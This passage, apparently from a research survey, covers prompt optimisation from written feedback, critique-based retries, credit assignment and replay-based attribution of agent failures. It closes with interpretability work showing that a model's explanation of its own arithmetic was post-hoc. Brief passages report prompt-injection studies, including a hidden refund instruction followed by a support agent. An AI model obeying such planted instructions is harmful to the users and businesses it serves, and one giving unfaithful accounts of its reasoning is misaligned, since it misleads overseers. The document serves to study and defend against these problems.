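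The two methods also differ in that GRPO adjusts the model's weights, while GEPA changes only its prompts. A prompt can tell a model to do something it can already do, such as search for the missing fact, and the prompts GEPA started from left out many such instructions. GRPO did best on competition mathematics, where the model may have lacked skill more than instructions. Prompts have the advantage that another model can use them. The ones GEPA wrote for Qwen raised the average score of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini by 9 points.

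GEPA's results don't show that its diagnoses were right, because it keeps a prompt that raises the score even if the diagnosis behind it was false. A false diagnosis usually leads to a prompt that doesn't raise the score, which GEPA discards, so the mistake wastes only a few attempts. The gains also depend heavily on how GEPA chooses which version to work on. Over four of the tasks, it gained 12.4 points with its usual method but only 6.1 when it always worked on the highest-scoring version, using the same kind of diagnosis in both cases.

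*When Does GEPA Merge Help?* (2026) offers some evidence that written diagnoses help improve prompts. With Qwen, rewriting a prompt after a diagnosis gained about ten times as much per step as GEPA's other method, combining parts of two existing prompts. When a 2,000-token limit cut off the diagnosing model's output on IFBench, none of the 61 truncated rewrites passed the test, though they might have failed simply because the prompts were unfinished.

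GEPA takes the parts of a system in turn, without first working out which of them caused a failure. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *NLPG*, instead follow a failure backwards through the record of which part used which output, much as Stallman and Sussman's program traced a contradiction back through its justifications. A language model writes a correction for each part it holds responsible. Liu and colleagues don't trust a correction that comes from a single failure, so they rank corrections by

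share of runs that support it × weight of the failure × the critic's confidence.

Every failed run has a weight of 1. A correction that 12 of 40 runs support, with a confidence of 0.8, scores 0.24, while one with the same confidence from a single run scores 0.02. Liu and colleagues' method averaged 59.0% with Qwen3 8B on the three tasks it shared with GEPA, which averaged 51.1%. This suggests that sending a correction to the right part of the system helps, but the two methods also differ in other ways.

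### Training on wrong answers

In several methods of this kind, the written feedback is called a "textual gradient". A language model is prompted three times, first to say how an answer should change, then to say how the instructions should change to produce the new answer, and finally to rewrite the instructions. These steps imitate backpropagation. If the comparison holds, training with wrong answers should ruin the result, because each correction would point in the wrong direction.

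Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet on expert-level science questions, arithmetic with made-up operations, and Web of Lies, puzzles about who is telling the truth. In some runs, the feedback contained wrong answers. They marked the next option on the list as correct for the science questions, added a random integer between −10 and 10 to the true answer for the arithmetic, and made up answers at random for Web of Lies. Each run went through 30 training questions, three at a time. They ran each set-up 30 times, or five times when the program also tested new prompts on a validation set before adopting them.

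Wrong answers caused no significant loss of accuracy on any of the three datasets. In the comparisons with 30 runs, the smallest p-value was 0.23, well above the threshold of 0.0125. Each of these comparisons had a 79% chance of detecting a large loss of 0.8 standard deviations, while those with five runs had only a 12% chance. The results therefore make a large loss unlikely, but the experiment could easily have missed a small one.

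Leaving the answers out altogether significantly lowered accuracy on Web of Lies when there was no validation, whether the program used the three-step method or a single request for a better prompt. There was no such effect on the other two datasets.

Melcer and colleagues think the feedback rarely teaches anything specific to a question and mostly teaches general habits, such as working step by step, using the right format, keeping answers short enough, or not giving up and answering "unknown". That would explain why wrong answers did so little harm. A made-up answer of "yes, no, yes" is useless as a solution to a puzzle, but the model can still learn from it that "unknown" was a bad reply. When the researchers trained the model on the same wrong answers ten times, it didn't learn them, though a network trained by ordinary gradients would be expected to.

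They also traced one very successful prompt back to a false diagnosis. A language model acting as critic said that everyone in a puzzle was telling the truth, when one person's status could not be determined. The next step generalized this into a claim that such puzzles always have definite answers, and the final prompt instructed the model never to accept "unknown" too early. The claim was false, but it raised the score because the model had been answering "unknown" far too often. Accurate feedback led to gentler advice, which the model didn't fully follow. The false rule is a shortcut that would presumably do harm on a set of puzzles where "unknown" was often right.

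A diagnosis helps more when there is a definite fault to find. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) tested this by planting a bad rule about rounding in an agent's instructions. GEPA and two other methods that revise an agent after its failures all removed the rule, and accuracy on new questions rose by 13 to 15 points. Without the planted rule, none of the methods improved the same agent on average. The experiment used one model and one fault, with four to eight runs of each method, but it suggests that GEPA's large gains depend partly on how much was wrong with or missing from the original instructions.

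### What a critique adds to another try

Feedback can also help a model correct a single answer. In *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took a model that had stopped improving under ordinary reward training. It still failed about 29% of its training questions on all four attempts. They showed the model its failed answers to these questions, along with one of three kinds of feedback, and asked it to try again.

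| Feedback | Questions it then solved |
|---|---|
| "The generated solution is incorrect" | 7.1% |
| The same, plus the correct final answer | 6.9% |
| A step-by-step critique by a language model | 55.4% |

The model solved some questions even after being told only that its answer was wrong. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that minimal feedback helps, but they don't report what happens if the model tries again without feedback. A model that solves a question 2% of the time will usually fail four attempts in a row, and would then solve about 8% of such questions in another four attempts by luck. The step-by-step critiques led to far more successes than luck could explain. Only about 60% of these critiques counted as valid, and some may have supplied part of the solution as well as finding the error.

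Zhang and colleagues then built these critiques into training with Critique-GRPO. GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that are all wrong. In that case, Critique-GRPO has the model revise its answers after reading critiques, adds some of the revisions to the group, and trains on the whole group with the usual reward. Across eight sets of problems, Qwen3-8B scored about 4.5 points higher with this method than with GRPO alone. A version in which the model critiqued its own answers scored 16.7 points higher than GRPO on the 2024 AIME, a difference of five of the 30 problems.

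They also give a mathematical argument for critiques. If a solution has L steps with S options each, a critique that identifies the first wrong step cuts the search from about S^L tries to about S × L. For the earlier lock with 20 switches, this means about 40 tries instead of about a million. The argument assumes that the critique correctly locates the first error.

*Seq@K* (2026) includes the comparison with plain retries, and the results depend on the task. With five attempts at programming problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 17 to 26 points higher when told that its earlier attempts had failed than when it made five independent attempts. It could work out for itself why the code had failed. On a benchmark called DKR, which grades answers against a list of criteria, the same kind of verdict added only one point on average across six models. Written critiques did no better there than independent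 retries unless the critic had seen the criteria, in which case they helped much more. A critique seems to be most useful when it contains information the model couldn't have worked out alone.

### When a model repeats the call it saw fail

An agent's record usually includes the exact text of each action, followed by the result. If an action fails, the agent reads both before its next step. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) measured how this affects small language models with 135 million to 1.7 billion weights.

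Gumaan measured how likely a model was to write a failing command before and after it read a record of that command failing. Reading the record made all six models more likely to write the command. When the choice was among four commands, the probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 to 0.54. When the models always wrote the most likely next token, they repeated the failed command exactly in 19% of cases, compared with none before reading the record.

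To find out whether the models had misunderstood the error message, Gumaan replaced it with a neutral one that acknowledged the command without reporting success or failure. The change in probability then splits into two parts:

total change = change from seeing the command with a neutral message + further change when the message reports failure.

About 83% of the increase came from the first part. Language models tend to copy text they have just read, and in these models that tendency outweighed the effect of the error message. When the models repaired programs, the real error message pushed them slightly away from the faulty code, but not nearly enough to offset the copying.

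Telling the models not to repeat the command made no real difference. Deleting the failed attempt and starting again made exact repeats 2.6 times as common, because a model that always picks the most likely token will do the same thing again in the same situation. Replacing the command with a description of the failure removed 76% of the effect and eliminated exact repeats. The information about the failure was the same, but the models could use it once they no longer had the original command to copy. Gumaan did not test larger models, which may be better at ignoring text they should not copy.

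### Moving reward to the events that explain it

An ordinary learning method can also use an explanation to assign credit. Reinforcement learning usually gives less credit to actions that came long before a reward. With a typical discount of 1% per step, an action 500 steps before the last one gets less than 1% of the last action's credit, even if it was the one that mattered. *Beyond Temporal Proximity* (Corcoll, Wei and Gilligan-Lee, 2026) replaces this with a method called Explanatory World Models. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reads the record of an attempt and lists the earlier events that explain each outcome, giving each event a weight between 0 and 1. A program then moves the reward to those events in proportion to their weights. It can repeat this for each event with its own explanation, and the total reward stays the same.

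Corcoll and colleagues give an example from Crafter, a survival game in which players gather materials and make tools. The player collects wood, makes a wooden sword and reaches stone, and gets 4 points when the game ends: 0.5 for the wood, 1.5 for the sword and 2 for the stone. The language model first lists these three achievements as the causes of the reward. It then lists what made each one possible, including the table the player had to build and the pickaxe needed for stone.

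The paper doesn't list the weights, so the ones here are invented. In the first round, wood, sword and stone get weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, so they receive 0.8, 1.2 and 2.0 points. In the second round, the sword's 1.2 points are split equally between wood and the table. Of the stone's 2.0 points, 80% go to the pickaxe and 20% to wood. Wood keeps its own 0.8 points because it has no earlier cause.

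| Event | Points after the first round | Points after the second round |
|---|---|---|
| Collect wood | 0.8 | 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.8 |
| Place table | 0 | 0.6 |
| Make wooden pickaxe | 0 | 1.6 |
| Make wooden sword | 1.2 | 0 |
| Reach stone | 2.0 | 0 |
| Total | 4.0 | 4.0 |

In the paper's own episodes, wood also gets the largest share, at about 1.6 to 1.8 points. The table and the pickaxe earned nothing in the game, and only the second round gives them any credit. The sword and the stone lose their credit, because the rule passes all of an event's credit to its causes, if it has any. That could discourage a player from making swords, which no later achievement here depends on. The training runs on Crafter used only one round.

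In those runs, all the reward came at the end. PPO, the method with a critic, did hardly better than a random player. Corcoll and colleagues also tested LaRe, in which a language model helps design a substitute reward. LaRe scored nearly as much as the new method in games of up to 150 steps, but only about half as much in games of up to 1,000. In WordCraft, where players combine items such as water and earth to make new ones, all the methods learned two-step recipes, but only the new method learned three-step ones. It did almost as well as a version that used the true recipes to assign credit, so the language model's explanations must have been close to correct.

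The results for recommending videos are more mixed. Corcoll and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on past viewing records, giving more weight to the examples that the explanations had credited. They tried six ways of asking for an explanation, and all of them made the model better at telling videos a user would like from ones they would skip, by up to 2 AUC points. Asking for broad preferences that would explain the user's behaviour worked best, ahead of asking what would have happened without each event. But LaRe did best on all four measures of how high the model ranked a video that the user liked.

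In another test, with simulated users, the language model inferred from the records that users leave when they see too many similar videos. The program then blocked any video that shared a tag with one of the last five. The average total reward rose from 3.8 to 6.7, or to 13.2 when the rule covered all earlier videos. A version with the true rule reached 15.7. Corcoll and colleagues acknowledge that these gains don't show that moving reward helps, because the rule simply prevented certain choices. They also tested a recommender at a streaming service on records of past recommendations. After training, its picks matched the service's actual recommendations 3.75 times as often as before, but they didn't compare this with any other method of assigning credit.

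On a dataset of film ratings, the new method did better than even a version that received the true reward for each recommendation. It did worse when Corcoll and colleagues replaced the films' names with meaningless labels. On video data with anonymous labels, it did worse than the version with the true rewards. The language model could still use the whole record to name causes, but it had no background knowledge of the items. Hammond had to give CHEF its rules about cooking, whereas this method gets similar knowledge from the language model's training text. It therefore needs fewer attempts at the new task partly because the language model has already had an enormous amount of training.

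### A model as its own teacher

Methods from 2026 let feedback change the weights more directly. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, call theirs SDPO (self-distillation policy optimization). A model answers a question and gets some feedback, such as an error message. The same model then reads the question together with the feedback, and calculates how likely it would now be to write each token of its original answer. The credit for a token is

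log(probability with feedback / probability without feedback).

In one example, the model wrote a program to list the numbers up to n, and the feedback was that the list shouldn't include n. The mistake was the "+ 1" in the program. Suppose the model gave it a probability of 0.9 without the feedback and 0.1 with it. Its credit is then ln(0.1/0.9) = −2.2, while tokens that the feedback doesn't affect get about zero. GRPO would have given every token the same penalty. Training on the per-token credits moves the model towards the probabilities it had with the feedback, so that it can do better without feedback.

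On recent programming problems, SDPO reached 48.8% with Qwen3-8B, compared with 41.2% for GRPO, and it matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many answers. To separate the effect of the feedback from that of giving each token its own credit, Hübotter and colleagues averaged the credit over each answer to get a single number, as in GRPO. This version did less well than full SDPO but still beat GRPO, so the content of the feedback helped even without separate credit for each token.

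After 60 training steps, the model reached 39.9% with error messages alone, 42.6% with one of its own correct answers to the same question instead, and 48.3% with both. Adding its failed attempt to both lowered this to 44.5%. When the untrained model was given its failed attempt, its next answer led to the same output 30% of the time, compared with 10% without it. This looks like the copying that Gumaan found, in a model several times larger than any in Gumaan's study.

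SDPO depends on the model's ability to make sense of feedback. It did worse than GRPO with a model of 1.5 billion weights. It also did worse on biology questions where the only feedback was a mark, though it beat GRPO on average across the science and tool-use tasks. SDPO involves no written diagnosis, so if the model works out why its answer was wrong, this shows up only in the changed probabilities.

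Training a model to imitate a teacher that scores higher can make the model worse. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) proves that this can happen even when the teacher is the same model with access to feedback that raises its score. Suppose a prize is behind one of two doors, and looking through the window first gives an 80% chance of finding it. A teacher who knows the answer goes straight to the right door. A student who copies this also skips the window, and finds the prize only half the time. *P^2O* (2026) reports a related result from training on answers produced with better prompts. Prompts written by a stronger model averaged 24.4% on hard practice problems, compared with 16.2% for prompts the trained model wrote itself, but they didn't lead to better results after training.

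*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) also trains a model's first answers on the ones it gives after reading a critique. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, turn the order around. They put the feedback before the question, as if it were an instruction, and train the model to write the answer that had received it. Afterwards they ask for an answer that would earn praise. In theory, this changes the probability of an answer to

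probability before × probability that such an answer gets that feedback, rescaled to add up to 1.

In this method, the model learns which answers go with which comments, and the comments don't have to explain anything. Suppose 20% of a model's programs are efficient, and reviewers call 70% of the efficient programs and 10% of the others "correct and efficient". Asking the model for a program that would get this comment should raise the share of efficient programs to 0.14/(0.14 + 0.08), or 64%. In early experiments, the method matched or beat GRPO and another method based on scores.

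### Evidence about the content of feedback

Much of this evidence compares feedback with no feedback, so any benefit could come from the extra text or the second try. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026) used a placebo to address this. It gave small programming models their own failed code, with either evidence from running it or generic diagnostic remarks in the same layout. The generic remarks did not work as well as the evidence. Models that saw only the failed code did no better than models that started afresh, and somewhat worse in this sample.

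*BenchTrace* (2026) looked at whether agents could avoid a failure after reflecting on it. Agents were significantly more likely to avoid it if they noticed the failure, found the step where it occurred and correctly diagnosed the cause, but less likely if they found the step without correctly diagnosing the cause. This is only a correlation, and some failures may be both easier to diagnose and easier to avoid.

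These results seem to conflict with those of Melcer and colleagues, whose wrong answers did no detectable harm, probably because the models had different things to learn. A habit such as giving up too early appears in almost any failed attempt, so the answer attached to it hardly matters. But a model that has to fix a particular program needs information about which input breaks it, and a false or generic remark doesn't provide that. The step-by-step critiques, the grading criteria in *Seq@K* and the names of the films all gave the learner specific information it didn't have.

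How much data written diagnoses save depends on how easily a model can make more attempts. *DecompGym* (2026) had several models design algorithms for optimization problems, giving 972 combinations of model and problem. The first attempt failed in 119 of these. A single retry after a written diagnosis solved 94 of the 119, compared with 67 for a fresh attempt. With diagnoses, the models solved 963 of the 972 within three attempts, while without diagnoses they needed ten attempts to reach the same total. Ten attempts with diagnoses solved 970. Diagnoses therefore make a real difference when a model has only two or three attempts, but add very little when it has ten.

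## Finding the step that made an agent fail

A written diagnosis usually identifies where in a run the fault occurred. An agent's run can be a hundred steps long, and the step that made the task fail may look harmless next to the failed commands and retries that followed it. Researchers call the search for this step failure attribution. They usually look for the decisive step, which is the earliest one whose correction would have led to success.

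Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, state the definition as a procedure. Keep everything before step t as it was, replace the action at t with a correct one, and let the system carry on. If it now succeeds, t is a decisive error, and the target is the first of these:

t* = min {t : correcting step t leads to success}.

This is a counterfactual, the kind of reasoning that Pearl and Mackenzie thought a machine needs to deal with blame.

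*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which several agents had to count the films that two rankings shared. At step 12, one agent fetched a correct table. At step 16, the decisive step, another agent read the table and put the eleventh film in the top ten instead of the tenth, *Demon Slayer*. The error became visible at step 19, where the answer was five films instead of six.

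### Agreement with a label

Who&When, a 2025 benchmark, made this a standard task. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems of cooperating agents, and people labelled the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step. The best accuracy at the time was 53.5% for identifying the agent and 14.2% for the step.

Newer models still tend to blame the right agent at the wrong step. When Deng and colleagues showed three 2026 models the whole record and asked directly which agent and step caused the failure, the models named the right agent about 62% of the time and the right step 15% to 18% of the time. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a wider gap for the older GPT-4o, which named the right agent 60% of the time and the right step 7% of the time on the runs from hand-built systems.

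The agent at fault is easier to guess than the step, since a run has far fewer agents than steps. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues also point out that the first mistake affects later steps, which often look worse. In one run, an agent clicked the wrong link at step 12 and landed on an irrelevant page, and its attempts to recover also went wrong. Anyone who judges each step separately will probably blame one of those attempts instead of the click.

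DeFA tries to avoid this by having a language model work out which steps used which earlier results. It then traces suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects. Stallman and Sussman's circuit program did something similar with its justifications, but it recorded them as it reasoned, whereas DeFA must infer the links from the text. The table compares DeFA with the simple request, using the model GLM-5.2 for both.

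| Correct answers (%) | Who&When: agent | Who&When: step | Who&When Pro: agent | Who&When Pro: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole record, one request | 62.5 | 17.9 | 67.4 | 69.7 |
| DeFA | 72.3 | 52.7 | 85.4 | 80.3 |

Many of the simple method's wrong answers were one step off. If such answers count as correct, its score on Who&When rises from 17.9% to 46.7%, while DeFA's rises only to 57.1%.

#### Planted errors

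The scores in the last two columns are higher partly because the labels come from a different source. *Who&When Pro* (2026) took successful runs, replayed each one exactly up to some step, and planted an error there. This produced 12,326 failed runs in which the faulty step was known.

Planted errors can leave traces, however. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a simple word-based classifier that scored each step's reasoning without seeing the task or any other step. It found the planted error in every run of a text-game agent and in 95% of another system's runs. GPT-4.1, which read whole runs, found 58.8% of the errors in the text-game runs.

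The text-game runs also revealed the planted error in a second way, because the agent's written reasoning stopped after it. Picking the last step with any reasoning was right 99.7% of the time. Models that Xu and Gao trained on these labels scored almost 100%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 points when the researchers added reasoning to the later steps. The models had learned a shortcut, much like the image classifiers that relied on a hospital's tag.

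A third benchmark mixes planted errors with natural ones. On this benchmark, a classifier that read one turn at a time found 65.7% of the planted errors but only 20% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1% and 54.5% respectively. A high score on planted errors is therefore weak evidence that a method can diagnose natural failures. *LongRCA Bench* avoids this problem by using 1,140 natural failures, but its scores again depend on human judgement.

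#### Always naming the last step

In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) examined three sets of customer-service runs, on which a rule that always names the last step was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time. These figures apply only to those three sets, though later work has quoted them as if they covered existing benchmarks in general. On Who&When, the best rule based only on position scored 12% on one part and 16% on the other.

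The three sets are unusual because most of their failures are omissions, in which the agent gave up before finishing. No single action made success impossible in these cases, so the labelling convention marks the point where the agent gave up, which is at or near the end. Naagarajan and Streif also replayed 596 failures, looking for an action that made success impossible. They found such an action in only 66 (11%), and on failures of that kind the last-step rule did hardly better than chance.

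A model that looks for the original mistake will score badly against such labels even if it reads the run well. On one set, a language model's score rose from 41% to 85% when the researchers told it that giving up counted as the decisive step, so most of its errors had come from using a different definition of that step.

### Causes and coincidences

Better labels would not solve a more basic problem. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue that no one can tell from a finished record whether something caused a failure or only occurred alongside it. For example, an agent may skip a check and then fail, but agents also skip checks in runs that succeed.

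One study used 24,000 runs to investigate how malicious instructions get past agents. In 84.9% of the successful attacks, the instruction had reached the agent in a response from an outside service. This doesn't show that such responses are especially dangerous, because 84.6% of the classifiable tasks delivered the instruction that way. After adjusting for the type of attack and the behaviour it aimed at, the study found no clear difference between service responses and local files.

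Comparing with the full set of tasks was enough to catch that mistake, but it would not be enough if some hidden factor, such as a confusing task, made agents both skip the check and fail. Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore want researchers to restore the run to an earlier state, change only what the explanation blames, and let the same agent continue. They would also accept a method that needs fewer resources, if someone has validated it against such tests.

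### ReplayRCA

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses replay to score diagnoses. Small language models act as agents in the simulated back office of an online shop, where they pay refunds, handle product recalls and correct stock levels. A program checks whether the final state is right. A second model, the diagnoser, then reads the whole record of a failed run. It is told that the run failed but not why, and it must name one step and one replacement action.

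The software then does the following:

1. It restores the shop to its exact state before the chosen step, checking that every recorded result comes out the same.
2. It carries out the replacement action, and the original agent continues alone.
3. It repeats this to get five continuations.
4. It restores the same state again, carries out the agent's original action, and gets five continuations from there.

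The score, called causal repair, is the difference between the two success rates:

causal repair = (1/k) Σ Y(t, a′) − (1/k) Σ Y(t, a).

Here t is the chosen step, a is the original action, a′ is its replacement, and k = 5 is the number of continuations. Y is 1 if a continuation succeeds and 0 if it fails.

Suppose an agent looks up an order at step 12 without having read the refund policy. One diagnoser replaces this action with opening the policy, and four of five continuations succeed. With the original action, one of five succeeds, because the agent sometimes reads the policy later anyway. Causal repair is the difference between the two success rates, 80 − 20 = 60 points. Another diagnoser replaces an earlier action, and three of five continuations succeed. Three of five also succeed with the original action, so causal repair is zero despite the 60% success rate.

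This subtraction makes a large difference because replaying the original action from a random step led to success 27.7% of the time. That happened even though the researchers had kept only failures that the agent tended to repeat.

The software discards or shortens any free text in the replacement action, so a diagnoser can't pass its explanation on to the agent, and the action has to correct the failure on its own.

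#### Thirteen models and 62 failures

The scores ranged from 51.3 points for Grok 4.7 to 32.3 for Claude Haiku 5.5. The order means little, because none of the 78 pairwise differences between models was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Haiku's score also rose to 47.4 when the researchers let it reason for longer.

Forcing GPT-6.1 Sol to change the last step lowered its score from 45.2 to 28.1. The last step was still the right one to change for some failures, such as those where the agent only had one more thing to do. Five of the 62 failures were not repaired by any model. Canale and Soulis note that some failures combine several independent mistakes, so correcting one leaves the others.

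In one run, the agent's email to a customer about compensation was missing or incomplete. Nine models corrected the email at step 43, which gained 60 or 80 points. Two others had the agent look up an order at step 34, which also gained 60. Gemini 3.8 Flash increased a refund at step 42. The agent succeeded in three of five continuations with the original refund and in none of five with the larger one, so this correction scored −60. A reader might have found all three diagnoses plausible.

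How often a model agreed with the others was a poor guide to how well it could repair failures. GPT-6 Astra chose the most popular step in 87% of the runs, more than any other model, but ranked eighth for causal repair. Diagnosing a failure afterwards also differs from preventing it. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 45.2 on finished runs but only 30.6 when it watched the same runs unfold and could step in once.

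#### A repair is not always the cause

A diagnoser can find a repair that works without identifying the original cause. Canale and Soulis describe an agent that doesn't read the policy at step 5 and pays the wrong refund at step 40. The diagnoser can have the agent read the policy at step 5 or pay the right amount at step 40. Either repair can work, though only the first corrects the original error.

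Some repairs need very little understanding of the error. In 33 of the failures, some of the information was in images, and in 17 of these the agent had never opened an attachment. Two of the diagnosers could read only text, but they did about as well on these failures as the other models did on average, because the best correction was often just to open the image. They could tell that the agent had overlooked something without knowing what the image showed or how it changed the answer.

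### Snapshots that leave something out

Replay works as a test only if the restored run matches the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp checked this in a simulation where tools sometimes fail at random. They saved snapshots at 24 points, restored several copies of each, and continued them with a fixed program instead of a language model.

The copies always matched one another, but they differed from the original run at 9 of the 24 points when tools failed 5% of the time, and at 20 of the 24 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the program's place in the sequence of random numbers that decided which tool calls would fail. Saving that as well made every copy match the original.

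Comparing the copies with each other would never have revealed the fault, and neither would checking the final outcome, which was the same in every case. No one has measured whether such differences would change a language model's behaviour. Canale and Soulis largely avoid the problem because their simulated shop involves no chance, but many real systems do involve it.

### When several steps share the blame

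The definition of a decisive step assumes that correcting one step would have prevented the failure, and that the first such step counts as the cause. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a support agent that reads a customer's message containing a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to pay, pays and writes a confirmation. The payment does the harm, but it only carries out the decision made in the step before.

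Shah's software looks for that decision by making the agent redo a step many times under the same conditions and measuring how often the outcome changes. But redoing a step also means redoing everything after it, so an irrelevant early step can seem to matter. The software therefore picks the latest step where redoing it still makes a clear difference.

Two steps can also cause a failure together. Suppose a run fails only if both go wrong, and each goes wrong 30% of the time when the agent redoes it. Redoing either step alone lowers the chance of failure from 100% to 30%, a fall of 70 points. The two falls add up to 140, though redoing both steps lowers the chance of failure by only 91 points, to 9%. Shapley values, which the pneumonia example used for age and asthma, settle this by averaging over the order:

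| Order | Fall due to first step | Fall due to second step |
|---|---|---|
| Redo first step, then second | 70 | 21 |
| Redo second step, then first | 21 | 70 |
| Average | 45.5 | 45.5 |

Shah tested the software on an artificial case like this one, and it estimated 44 and 45 points. The usual definition would have assigned all the blame to the earlier step, since correcting either step would have saved the run. All of Shah's tests used artificial cases with known causes, not failures of real agents.

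#### Watching the chance of success fall

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, applied a similar idea to a real coding agent. They took 47 failed attempts to fix software bugs, restored each one at many different steps, and let the agent continue at least eight times from each. The share of continuations that succeed is the value of that point, V(t). The loss at step t is

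V(t − 1) − V(t),

and the decisive step is the one with the largest loss. In one run, 9 of 32 continuations succeeded from just before step 6 and none of 32 from just after it. At that step the agent had only searched for a file, but the search turned it towards the wrong part of the program.

The decisive step typically came 28% of the way through a run. In 35 of the 47 runs, it came no later than the agent's first change to the code, so the agent had usually gone wrong before it did anything that looked like a mistake. In 17 runs, a single step accounted for at least half the drop in the chance of success. In the other 30, the drop was spread over several steps, so naming one of them as decisive would be somewhat arbitrary.

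Four OpenAI models then read the same records and named the first mistake. Only 7 of their 188 answers matched the decisive step. At 66% of the steps they named, the agent's chance of success did not drop. The two newest models also named a mistake in eight of ten successful runs. A human reader was only slightly better at finding a drop. The researchers tested ten of the steps the reader named, and the chance of success did not drop at five of them.

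This looks much worse than the results from ReplayRCA, but the two tests measure different things. The curve shows where the agent did worse than usual. If an agent nearly always makes the same mistake at some point, its chance of success is already low beforehand, so the value doesn't drop when it makes the mistake again. Canale and Soulis chose failures that the agent kept repeating, and let the diagnoser supply an action the agent might never have tried. A reader could therefore name a real mistake and still miss the largest drop.

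### Does finding the step improve the agent?

A diagnosis can be used to decide when to abandon an attempt. Shen and colleagues simulated a rule that restarts the task when starting over with the remaining steps is at least 10 percentage points more likely to succeed than continuing. This raised the success rate from 44% to 57%. Restarting at the step a model had named lowered the success rate by 3 to 8 points, because the models often named a step too late or interrupted runs that would have succeeded.

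The comparison favors the measured rule because the researchers assumed the rule would never interrupt a successful run. But in 240 real restarts, the agent succeeded 39% of the time, compared with 26% when it continued without restarting. With a weaker agent, the simulated gain was only 5 points.

Like a critic, the rule shows that the agent's chance of success has fallen but not why. Measuring that chance took an average of 331 continuations per failed run, which is far too many for everyday use. Someone who could run that many attempts and recognize a success would usually have solved the task already.

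Other methods feed a diagnosis back to the agent. *AgenTracer* trains a small model to locate errors, using runs in which researchers either replayed a failure with a correction or planted a fault. On Who&When, this model scored up to 18 points higher than large models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two related methods change the failed run itself. DoVer edits a plan or message at a saved step and resumes from there, while CausalFlow replaces a step and, where it can, reruns the steps that follow.

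A success after such a correction doesn't show that the diagnosis helped, because the agent might have recovered anyway. Canale and Soulis cite a dataset on which unguided reruns repaired 6.9% of failures, while in their own shop, continuing from a random step succeeded 27.7% of the time. A method that rescues 30% of failures would help a lot in the first setting but very little in the second. They write that none of the earlier replay methods they reviewed, including AgenTracer and CausalFlow, subtracts the success rate of the original action at the same step. These methods' gains may therefore include recoveries that would have happened without them.

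Causal repair removes those recoveries, and the scores of 32 to 51 points show that a good correction can make a failing run succeed. But the agent learns nothing from the correction and may make the same mistake in the next task.

The best evidence about later tasks comes from Deng and colleagues, who added DeFA's diagnoses to Trace2Skill, a program that turns lessons from past runs into written instructions. Accuracy on new tasks was 6 to 15 points higher than with the standard version. Since the standard version also learns from past runs, the gain suggests that the quality of the diagnosis matters, not just having feedback. Similarly, GEPA's prompts improved when there was a definite fault to find.

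It doesn't show that the diagnoses were true. DeFA named the wrong step in almost half the Who&When runs, so it probably made many such errors here too. A lesson such as "check every row of the table" can be useful even if it comes from the wrong step. Researchers could test whether the diagnoses need to be correct by deliberately giving Trace2Skill ones that name the wrong step, much as Melcer and colleagues trained prompts on wrong answers.

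## Whether a language model's account of its own decision is true

DeFA and similar methods explain what an agent did from the record it left. A language model can also explain its own decisions, but its account may be wrong even though the decisions happened inside it. People often get the reasons for their own choices wrong, as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers did, and language models learned to explain things largely from what people write.

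### How Claude adds 36 and 59

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, to add 36 and 59 and answer in one word. It answered 95. When they asked how it got that answer, it replied that it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1 and added the tens.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how the model added 36 and 59 and found a different method from the one it had described. One path through the network added something near 36 to something near 60 and got a total near 92. A parallel path used only the last digits and a memorized fact, that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together the two paths gave 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

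Claude said it had added two numbers by carrying the 1. This is a correct way to add, but Claude had used a different method, and its account was a post-hoc justification. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests this happened because Claude learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people had written, but had to learn to do sums in its head without that guidance and developed its own method.

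Lindsey and colleagues traced the computation by building a substitute for part of the network out of 30 million units called features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many respond to something a person can recognize, such as a number ending in 9. They ran the problem through the substitute, calculated how much each active feature contributed to later ones and to the answer, and left out the minor contributions. This gave them a diagram of possible causes, which they could test on Claude itself by suppressing a feature or swapping it for another.

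One such test used scientific references, where the feature for 6 + 9 was also active. Claude had to predict the year that volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* came out, which is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. Like replay, this tests a counterfactual, but it does so by changing something inside the network.

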